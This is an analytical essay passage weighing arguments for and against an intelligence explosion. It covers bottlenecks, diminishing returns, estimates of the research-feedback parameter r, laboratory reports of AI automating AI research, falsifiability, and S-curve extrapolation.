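In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a simpler version of the objection. Like the opponent Chalmers imagined, he supposes that each improvement is half as large as the last, and in his example intelligence never exceeds twice its starting level. In a point-by-point reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy observes that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ….

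Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but the harmonic series grows so slowly that it gives little support for an explosion. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, and about 10⁴³ to pass 100. The example shows only that diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. How fast intelligence would grow depends on how quickly the gains shrink and how quickly one generation follows another.

### Slow steps and physical limits

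A process with many steps can go little faster than its slowest step allows. If a share f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/k).

When nine-tenths of the work becomes a thousand times faster, the whole becomes only 9.9 times faster, and it can never become ten times faster, however much faster that part gets. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and uses it to argue that a single step that is hard to speed up could be enough to slow self-improvement. His examples include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity.

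The formula applies to any route, but the slow step differs between routes. Embryo selection, for example, doesn't depend on chip factories, but the selected children need time to grow up. A critic who uses bottlenecks to argue against every route therefore has to find one in each, or one that they all share. Even then, a bottleneck can allow a great deal of change. If research went ten times faster, a century of progress would take a decade, and most people would call that explosive.

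Much the same is true of physical limits. Thorstad explains that chips can't keep improving in the old way because more transistors in the same area produce more heat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits apply to silicon chips, but the brain runs on about 20 watts without any transistors, so the laws of physics allow at least one much more energy-efficient way to think. Thorstad is surely right that any path eventually runs into resource constraints and physical laws, but this doesn't establish whether the limits are near the human level.

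Walsh lists limits that apply to any thinking machine, such as the speed of light. He also suggests that intelligence may have limits of its own, as the size of primates' brains seems to limit the size of their social groups. He says there is no reason to think humans are close to the limit, and little reason to think the limit is far beyond them. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice. Neither has much evidence, though Chalmers's point that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the best possible design somewhat supports Yampolskiy.

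Walsh also appeals to computational complexity. Some problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that even exponential improvement in computers can't keep up, and no program can solve every case of an undecidable problem. Like the 2024 theorem about learning human behaviour, these results concern the hardest cases of a problem. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence wouldn't have to solve those cases. The comparison with apes provides another answer, since the same theorems apply to human beings and didn't prevent them from going to the Moon.

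### Whether intelligence has a scale

Computers have grown in power much faster than in intelligence. One of the best chips of 1972 had 3,500 transistors, and one of the best of 2022 had 114 billion. Thorstad remarks that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

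Whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points makes the stronger player's expected score 10^(d/400) times the weaker player's. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each decade. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad's evidence shows that equal steps on familiar scales need ever larger multiples of computing power, but it can't show how much each step adds to a system's ability to do AI research, which is what the explosion depends on. Defenders also lack an agreed scale on which intelligence is growing exponentially.

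Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence consists of many different abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician. Kelly expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things. He thinks none will be better at everything, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another.

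Even if intelligence consists of many abilities, one mind can be ahead of another in all of them, and "smarter" then has a clear meaning. Trade-offs don't prevent this when resources grow. A designer with a fixed budget may have to choose between a computer's speed and its memory, but a present-day phone has more of both than a desktop computer from 1990. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require superiority in everything. As Chalmers pointed out, one ability is enough if it helps to create systems with still more of it. A machine that was bad at remembering where acorns are buried could still be very good at designing machines.

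Some of Kelly's other claims apply to particular routes. He thinks only something very like living brain tissue could think very much as people do in real time. If so, emulation on silicon would fail, but the alien minds he expects might still surpass us. He also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. If it were, that would rule out every route, but Kelly offers no evidence that it is, only the general observation that physical quantities are finite.

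### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network toolkit Keras and later the first of the ARC tests, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. In his view, designing an AI takes a whole civilisation, with books, computers and mathematics that many people built up over a long time, and one superhuman AI could no more do it alone than one person could.

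Yudkowsky answered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the former Singularity Institute, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Among other things, he objected to Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is far more orderly than a random choice among possible worlds, and used a coin that may be biased as an example. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of another head as

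(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

One learner can be more general than another, even though neither would do well in a world without patterns. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time can predict its flips slightly better than Laplace's rule can. But the rule nearly catches up after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, a person will notice the pattern, while Laplace's rule will only arrive at a one-in-three chance of heads.

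Chollet also argued that people with very high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, so a superhuman AI would not either. Yudkowsky objected that all humans have nearly the same brain, so comparing them doesn't show what a much more capable mind could do, just as the achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee wouldn't have shown that people would reach the Moon. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, so if Chollet's argument means that no individual mind can be much more capable than ours, the same reasoning would wrongly imply that no mind can be much more capable than a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, as a machine that outgrew human culture, because it surpassed everything people had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself.

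Go is a favourable example because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games in a few days. Nobody can simulate a human body that accurately or that quickly. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no one could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Doctors who want to know how many patients survive five years after a treatment have to wait five years, even if a superintelligence designed the trial.

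This objection is the most general so far, because it applies to machines, emulations, enhanced people and networks alike. It is also compatible with the rise of humans, who needed many thousands of years to get from stone tools to rockets. Yudkowsky concedes part of it. He guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but could do no new experiments in physics or biology, might make progress 50 times faster. By the formula for slow steps, a 50-fold gain means that about 2 per cent of the work can't be sped up. The strength of the objection depends on that share, which is much larger in medicine than in mathematics. A mind that chose its experiments well could also learn more from each one. The thinkism objection gives good reason to expect some changes to come slowly after superintelligence arrives, but it doesn't show that software research would be slow.

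### Doing a task and improving the doer

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against the Singularity is that its defenders confuse being good at a task with being good at improving one's own ability. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that people had improved the algorithms, with difficulty, rather than the algorithms improving themselves. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning. Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He answers that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research as well. That is true, but the intelligence explosion is supposed to explain how superintelligence arises, so the reply assumes part of what it needs to show.

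Chalmers offered one piece of evidence for the link between intelligence and design. He suggested that the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person was small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad has two good replies. A single case from the earliest days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had not yet been made, can't show that the pattern will continue through many generations of machines. And many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

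Two of Walsh's other objections pose less of a problem. He says that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess, so speed alone isn't intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of lessons. That reply is weak, but the objection doesn't affect machines that already think well enough to do research. Walsh also sees no reason why the human level should be a tipping point. It need not be one for intelligence in general, but it matters because people currently do the research, so a machine that matches them at it can take over that work. Whether machines can do this no longer has to be settled by definition, because the laboratories now have AI systems working on AI.

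### The economics of the loop

If AI systems take over AI research, will progress speed up or slow down? Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note they describe as rough, answer with a single number, r. For software, r is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. The definition leads to the pace of progress as follows:

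1. To double efficiency, the total research effort to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency also doubles the amount of research it does each month.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

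Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, but there is no sudden change at that point. With r at 0.8 there is no explosion, yet software still improves a thousandfold within a working lifetime. An objection that lowers the estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.8 therefore defeats the claim of runaway growth but still allows a great deal of growth.

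The calculation assumes that r stays constant. Davidson and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches its limits, so any period of acceleration would be part of an S-shaped curve. Thorstad could accept this, and the remaining disagreement would be about how many doublings come before progress slows.

Estimates of r vary widely. Davidson and colleagues cite figures from Epoch AI of about 1.4 for programs that classify photographs, 1.1 for a common kind of planning problem, 0.8 for chess and 3.5 for another class of problem-solving programs. They also cite a later estimate of 1.2 for AI software as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate counts new abilities as well as efficiency and allows for limited computing power. Each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 0.6 times as long at the top.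 Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration from software alone at roughly 50 per cent, leaving aside regulation and other human decisions that might slow it.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the disagreement among experts to poor data and poor models. In the historical data, the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both growing, so it is hard to tell which was responsible for progress. We would learn more from an experiment that varied one and held the other fixed than from more estimates based on the same data.

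### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires computers. If a million of them had to share the same computers, most might spend their time waiting. Suppose research output depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, so doubling the researchers alone raises output by a factor of √2. Step 4 then has √2 in place of 2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. With the photograph figure of 1.4 for r, each doubling would take 16 per cent longer than the one before.

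Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine this bottleneck and a second one, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. They conclude that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop, and suggest about 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for r after accounting for the compute that experiments need. According to a summary of their paper on the forum LessWrong, the main reason is that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same computers can run more of them as research advances.

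If the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as software improves, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers, and the √2 becomes a 2 again. This works when researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can only judge an idea in a model as large as the best existing ones, more efficient training won't help much, because the best models keep getting larger. Which case is closer to the truth probably varies by idea, and it seems reasonable for Eth and Davidson's range to extend well to either side of 1.

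### What the laboratories have measured

AI already does a good deal of AI research, though people still choose what to work on. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. In September, the company said that Claude now led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, so they need independent confirmation. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

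These reports largely answer Walsh's complaint that learning systems play no part in improving learning systems. They don't give a value for r, because they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. Even if Claude's 26 per cent of the work would otherwise take 26 per cent of the time, and Claude finished it instantly, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Epoch's Capabilities Index has risen since 2024 with no clear acceleration, but a speedup of that size would be hard to see in it.

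There is also evidence of slow steps elsewhere. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions from two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that judging which results are worth having is currently harder to automate than writing code. This gap may close, as gaps in coding have. If it doesn't, AI could write nearly all the code while progress continued at about its present speed.

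### Three loops instead of one

Better software is only one way for AI to speed up its own development. AI could also design better chips, and robots could build more of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate r for each of these loops and the odds that it would accelerate:

| Loop | What improves | Estimate of r | Odds of acceleration alone | Odds together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
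| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Around 1 or slightly higher | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and the methods of making them | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chips and factories | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

Davidson and colleagues start their estimate of r for chip technology at about 5, based on recent evidence on how much computing power a dollar buys. They lower this to 3 because research also needs equipment, double it because faster chips allow more capable models, and reduce it again because good ideas are running out. They keep the odds at 65 per cent partly because experts think the present way of making chips is near its limits. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is at least 1 while materials last, and higher if the robots also find better ways to build.

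An argument that software is close to the best possible would therefore leave two loops open, just as an argument against language models leaves other routes open. The loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues add their r values, so software and chip technology, each at 0.6, would accelerate together although neither could alone. The two loops other than software would start more slowly, because new chip designs have to be made in factories and a new factory takes years to build. A critic who ruled out the software loop would have a strong case against an explosion within months but a much weaker one against an explosion over a few decades.

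The loops also share weaknesses. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2, or 96.5 per cent. The lower figure of 90 per cent fits the view of Davidson and colleagues that the same disappointments could affect several loops. If more computing power stopped producing more intelligence, both chip loops would weaken. If research were limited mainly by experiments or materials, more intelligence would do little for it, and all three loops would weaken. Kelly and Chollet believe the second possibility, which would also apply to enhanced humans, since a society of enhanced geneticists would gain little from being cleverer. This possibility is the best candidate for an objection to the explosion that holds whatever the route.

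### Superintelligence without an explosion

Most of these critics don't deny that superintelligence is coming. Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass humans in 30 or 40 years, and thought people might have to do much of the programming themselves, painfully. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI. Thorstad does not even claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. Their arguments mainly concern the claim of explosive growth, with some consequences for timing, rather than the claims that superintelligence is possible and will eventually arrive.

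If they are right, superintelligence could still come from a long series of ordinary improvements, each harder than the one before. Only a limit on intelligence close to the human level would prevent that by every route, and neither Walsh nor Kelly gives evidence for such a limit. Whether the result would be a Singularity in Vinge's sense depends on what the new minds could do to the world. They might transform mathematics and software quickly even if changes in medicine and construction had to wait for trials and factories.

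The physicist Eric Chaisson goes further in accepting superintelligence but still rejects the Singularity. As Eden explains, Chaisson compares galaxies, living things, societies and machines by their energy rate density, the energy flowing through each gram of a system per second. This has risen at an accelerating rate as more complex systems have appeared, and he treats superintelligence as the next step in the same process. That may be fair on a cosmic scale, but it is little comfort to anyone living through the change. The arrival of humans was also one more step by this measure, and the survival of the other apes now depends largely on what humans decide.

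## Can the appeal to other routes ever be shown wrong?

A defender of the Singularity who loses an argument about language models can turn to emulation, then to embryo selection, then to a method nobody has invented yet. Critics complain that nothing could ever count against a belief defended this way. Vinge gave them some grounds in 1983, when he first wrote about the Singularity. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he was more certain that it would happen than how, and he wrote that the process could not yet be predicted but was "not important". Someone who holds that view has little reason to doubt the Singularity when one route fails.

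The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that a single example can confirm a claim that something exists somewhere, at some time, but no number of failed searches can refute it. "Someone will create superintelligence some day, somehow" is such a claim. One superintelligence would refute the opposite claim, that nobody ever will, but no number of failures could prove it. A prediction with a method and a date, such as that a language model will be superintelligent by 2035, is easier to test because anyone can check it once the date has passed.

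Evidence can still make a claim less likely without refuting it. Let S be the claim that superintelligence will arrive this century, and E some piece of good news that may or may not come. Then

P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + P(not E) × P(S | not E).

Suppose a defender gives S a 50 per cent chance. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that language models will be running whole research programmes by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of S to 90 per cent if they were. If they aren't, she has to lower it to 40 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Other routes can make the drop smaller, but they can't remove it. So a defender who counts every advance as evidence for S can't consistently answer every setback by naming another route and leaving her estimate unchanged.

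### Imagination, faith and strong claims

In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that he saw no reason at all to believe in a coming Singularity. He said that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. His examples were domed cities, commuting by jet pack and nuclear-powered cars, which people had promised when he was a child.

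Pinker's remark is a good answer to anyone who treats a list of routes as evidence. But his examples mostly show that a possible thing may never happen. Engineers could probably have built a domed city if anyone had wanted one enough to pay for it. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would just let someone else get it first. Domed cities offered no such advantage. Vinge's argument explains why people would keep trying to build superintelligence, but not why they would succeed.

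Pinker accepts that machines can think in some sense. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls AI "an existence proof of one of the great ideas in human history", namely that knowledge and reason need no immaterial soul. The brain is a better existence proof for the defender, but like Moravec's comparison with birds, it supports human-level AI better than it supports superintelligence.

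Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make a harsher charge. They ask what could justify believing in something momentous that nobody has seen, and they allow three answers:

- Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument.
- Empiricists require direct perception of the thing or event.
- Fideists think one may believe without evidence, or even against it.

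They find neither proof nor perception to support a Singularity within about a century, so they class its believers as fideists. They add that this kind of faith may be acceptable in religion but has no place in science or engineering. In the longer 2012 version, written with Paul Bello, they say that the Singularity may still come and that their objection is to the grounds for believing in it.

This scheme has no place for most reasoning about the future. Nobody can deduce or yet observe how high the sea will be in 2100, but a scientist who estimates it from evidence is not relying on faith. Vinge similarly replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, so planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. He granted that some people in the field may act partly on faith, and he thought entrepreneurs needed a little of it.

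Bringsjord and Bringsjord also argued against the Singularity by observing that, in 2011, a bright toddler could still converse far better than any machine. Language models have since become fluent, so that observation no longer holds. Fluency is a long way from superintelligence, but if such an observation can count against belief in the Singularity, then evidence does bear on that belief.

Some believers in the Singularity can fairly be accused of relying on faith. Fisher and Severini separate a strong view, on which a transformation is inevitable, from a weak one, on which it is likely. They place Bostrom in the second group because he made his forecast depend on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Kurzweil belongs in the first group, since he traces a single law of accelerating returns from the Big Bang onwards. He has also called the Singularity our "destiny",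 and it is hard to say what observation could count against that claim.

Thorstad asks for more evidence instead of alleging faith. He argues that a claim as strong as the intelligence explosion needs many excellent reasons, and that we should give it very little credence until people supply them. For him, showing that such growth is physically possible, that the evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it is not enough. To show how strong the claim is, he calculates how long a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take at familiar rates. At 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip once did, it would take 20 years.

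His demand is fair, and naming more routes doesn't meet it, because a list of ways to start the process doesn't show how fast it would go. But the demand, like his separate reasons for expecting growth to slow, applies to explosive growth. It has less force against the claim that superintelligence is possible. Anyone who denies that possibility has to hold that evolution happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence, which is also a strong claim.

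### What counts as a defeater

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument in New York and wrote a scathing account for the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Each step of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", and Chalmers apparently told the audience that a defeater was anything that humans or nature might put in the way of AI. Pigliucci replied that the argument then amounts to saying that something is true unless something proves it isn't. He also accused Chalmers of giving no reasons for his premises and leaving others to disprove them.

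The published paper answers both complaints. It gives reasons, including the emulation argument, and it limits defeaters to things that keep people or machines from using a capacity they have. Chalmers explicitly refuses to count everything that would prevent a Singularity, because that would make his conclusion "near-trivial". If people try hard in good conditions and fail, they lacked the capacity, and one of his premises is false. Suppose historians look back from the year 2500 and find no superintelligence:

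| What the historians find | Effect on Chalmers's conclusion |
|---|---|
| A nuclear war ended the research | None, because the war was a defeater |
| Governments banned the research and the ban held | None, because the ban was a defeater |
| Well-funded researchers tried for centuries and never reached the human level | False, because the first premise failed |
| Machines matched people, but nobody could make them any more intelligent | False, because the second premise failed |
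| Researchers knew what to build, but it cost more than anyone could pay | Unclear |

The last row is a weakness. Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either. A defender could therefore blame every failure on a lack of money. Stating beforehand how much money a fair trial requires would prevent this.

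The argument could be shown wrong, but probably not in the lifetime of anyone now alive, because Chalmers allows centuries for superintelligence to arrive. The argument also doesn't establish how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers thinks that facts about AI alone cannot exclude them, so anyone who claims without conditions that superintelligence will come needs a further argument about wars, bans and human motives.

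### Vinge's signs of failure

Vinge did more than most defenders to say what would show him wrong. His 1993 test was that hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s if machine intelligence was impossible, and it didn't. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, gives a fuller set of symptoms. He still thought the Singularity the likeliest future short of a catastrophe, but he imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the software:

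1. Writing software remains a job for human engineers.
2. Large projects that try to use the growing power of computers fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide it.
3. Customers stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use properly.
4. Manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight.
5. Research on new materials stagnates too, partly because it needs better computers.

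These signs are useful because they are specific. Moore's law has slowed, but for known physical reasons, so this is not the failure Vinge described. The other symptoms are mostly absent. AI now writes much of the code at companies such as Anthropic, and demand for the most powerful chips has grown enormously. This is good evidence against that one scenario, but it doesn't show that the Singularity is coming, since software could keep improving for decades and still level off short of superintelligence.

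The signs also don't cover every route. A reader in 2040 could conclude from them that AI had stalled, and that emulation and interfaces probably had too, but they have little bearing on embryo selection. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, an address to computer engineers, Vinge (2005) likewise sorts possible futures by what happens to hardware. In one, hardware and software reach an equilibrium, and programmers can only choose between digging through old code and reinventing it.

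According to IEEE Spectrum (2018), the economist William Nordhaus reasoned in a 2015 paper that machines would have to replace human labour at an increasing rate before any Singularity, so productivity should rise ever faster. He found instead that it had grown slowly for a long time. This was a reasonable argument that no Singularity was near in 2015. Vinge had also expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the event approached. But he thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it, and a defender can use this to explain away any missing sign. However, a defender who counts rising productivity as evidence for a Singularity should also count slow productivity growth as evidence against it.

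### Who has to prove what

Pigliucci holds that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a novel claim. That rule is sensible, but "there will never be a superintelligence" is also a claim. Defending it means ruling out every route, including those nobody has thought of, which takes something like a law of nature or a limit on intelligence itself. Someone who says only that nobody has yet made the case for superintelligence just has to answer the evidence that others offer.

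Someone who says that superintelligence will come soon has to defend at least one specific route that could be ready in time, and pointing to slower routes doesn't help. For example, embryo selection can't support a forecast for 2035, because a child conceived today would still be in primary school then. Fisher and Severini think that people who call the transformation inevitable have the most to prove. This seems right, since someone who claims inevitability must show both that some route will work and that nothing will stop people from following it.

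Defenders sometimes avoid the burden by switching claims. Imagine a founder who tells investors that language models will surpass every human expert within five years. A critic objects that the models don't learn from experience. The founder replies that brains are only machines, and that if language models fail, emulation or some new kind of network could still work. The critic grants that this may be true in the long run, and the next day the founder repeats the five-year forecast to another investor. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel has called this manoeuvre the motte and bailey, after a type of medieval castle. Its inhabitants live in the bailey, a pleasant courtyard that is hard to protect, and retreat to the motte, a mound with a tower, when attacked. A simple test is whether the route named in the reply could meet the original date.

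Critics make the opposite switch when they refute a forecast and conclude that the whole idea is wrong. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling called the Singularity an end-of-history notion that was "showing its age", since it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. But Vinge had written that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005, so an intelligible world in 2004 was what he had predicted. If the Singularity hasn't happened by the end of 2030, critics can fairly say that Vinge's forecast failed, but they will need another argument to show that it won't happen in 2060.

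### One rising curve

Defenders make the same kind of error as critics do about failed routes when they take one successful method, or one line on a graph, as proof that the Singularity is coming. A route that reached superintelligence would settle the matter, but a method that has worked so far could still stop short of it.

People have been extending curves in this way for over a century. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later applied it to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

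In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Nordmann gives a more recent case. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain–computer interface, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. If the speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have reached about a million bits per second in 2025, but Neuralink's users have managed about 8 bits per second. Nordmann shows that extrapolation is a poor reason to expect the Singularity, but he doesn't examine Good's argument, which isn't based on extrapolation.

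The most thorough critic of the curves is the physicist Theodore Modis, who reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for a forecasting journal. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, contends that every exponential curve in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

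M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when growth reaches half the ceiling, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀ the curve is almost the same as the exponential M × e^(α(t − t₀)). When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, the exponential is higher than it by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is about 1 per cent at 1 per cent of the ceiling, which is too small to notice in real data, but it grows to 15 per cent at 13 per cent of the ceiling, which is easy to see.

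Kurzweil writes of a "knee", the point at which an exponential curve starts to look explosive. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. If "knee" means the moment when growth begins to transform society, he puts it at roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling. For example, American oil production was at about 7 per cent in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses. On this estimate, a trend at its knee would grow only about 7 to 14 times larger, too little for a Singularity. Modis also found that an S-curve fitted American economic output about three times better than the exponential Kurzweil drew.

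Kurzweil had already granted that single technologies level off, but he argues that a new one takes over each time, so progress as a whole follows a cascade of S-curves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who disagrees with him about when the Singularity will happen, credits him in *The Singularity Is Far* with knowing that every exponential is an S-curve in disguise. Modis replies that the cascade is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The cascade is another form of the appeal to other routes, and it has the same weakness. Unless Kurzweil says how soon the next technology must arrive, no plateau can count as evidence against him.

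Modis is right that a rising curve proves very little. But the formula also weakens his own argument, because if early data can't distinguish an S-curve from an exponential, they can't show how high the ceiling is either. His own estimates show how hard the ceiling is to guess. He estimated that the number of transistors on a chip would grow at most eightfold more. Leading processors of 2012 had about 3 billion, which would give a limit of about 24 billion, but one of the best chips of 2022 had 114 billion. He also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it is now above 90 per cent.

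In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tests the two curves against history. He dates the great milestones of the past and finds that an exponential trend would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. That is evidence against Kurzweil, though it depends on what counts as a milestone, and some people would include the advances in neural networks since 2012. The S-curve puts the next milestone at about 2033, and Modis suggests it may be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He takes this as confirmation that there is no need for a Singularity, but a critic of scaling could hardly cite it as a forecast that AI will stall.

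### What should lower confidence in every route

A defender can avoid the charge of unfalsifiability by naming in advance observations that would count against all the routes together. Several such observations are possible, although none would be conclusive.

The evidence against the appeal to other routes would be much stronger if several unrelated methods stalled at the same level than if only one did. If language models, brain emulations and enhanced people all matched the best human researchers and then failed to improve for decades despite plenty of funding, the most likely explanation would be a limit on intelligence itself.

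If many fast emulations of a gifted scientist worked for thousands of years of their own time without finding a way to become more intelligent, it would be hard to believe that slower people working on embryos or interfaces would do better.

A worldwide ban might hold for decades despite fierce competition between countries and companies. This would not affect whether superintelligence is possible, but it would lower the odds that anyone will create it, and it would refute Vinge's claim that if the Singularity can happen, it will.

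Lastly, AI might take over nearly all of AI research without making it any faster. The most natural explanation would be Kelly's, that experiments limit the speed of research no matter who does the thinking. This result would count against an explosion by any route, though not against a slow approach to superintelligence. It is also the only one of these observations that could be made within a few years. Outsiders could make it only if they had figures for both the speed of the laboratories' research and AI's share of the work.
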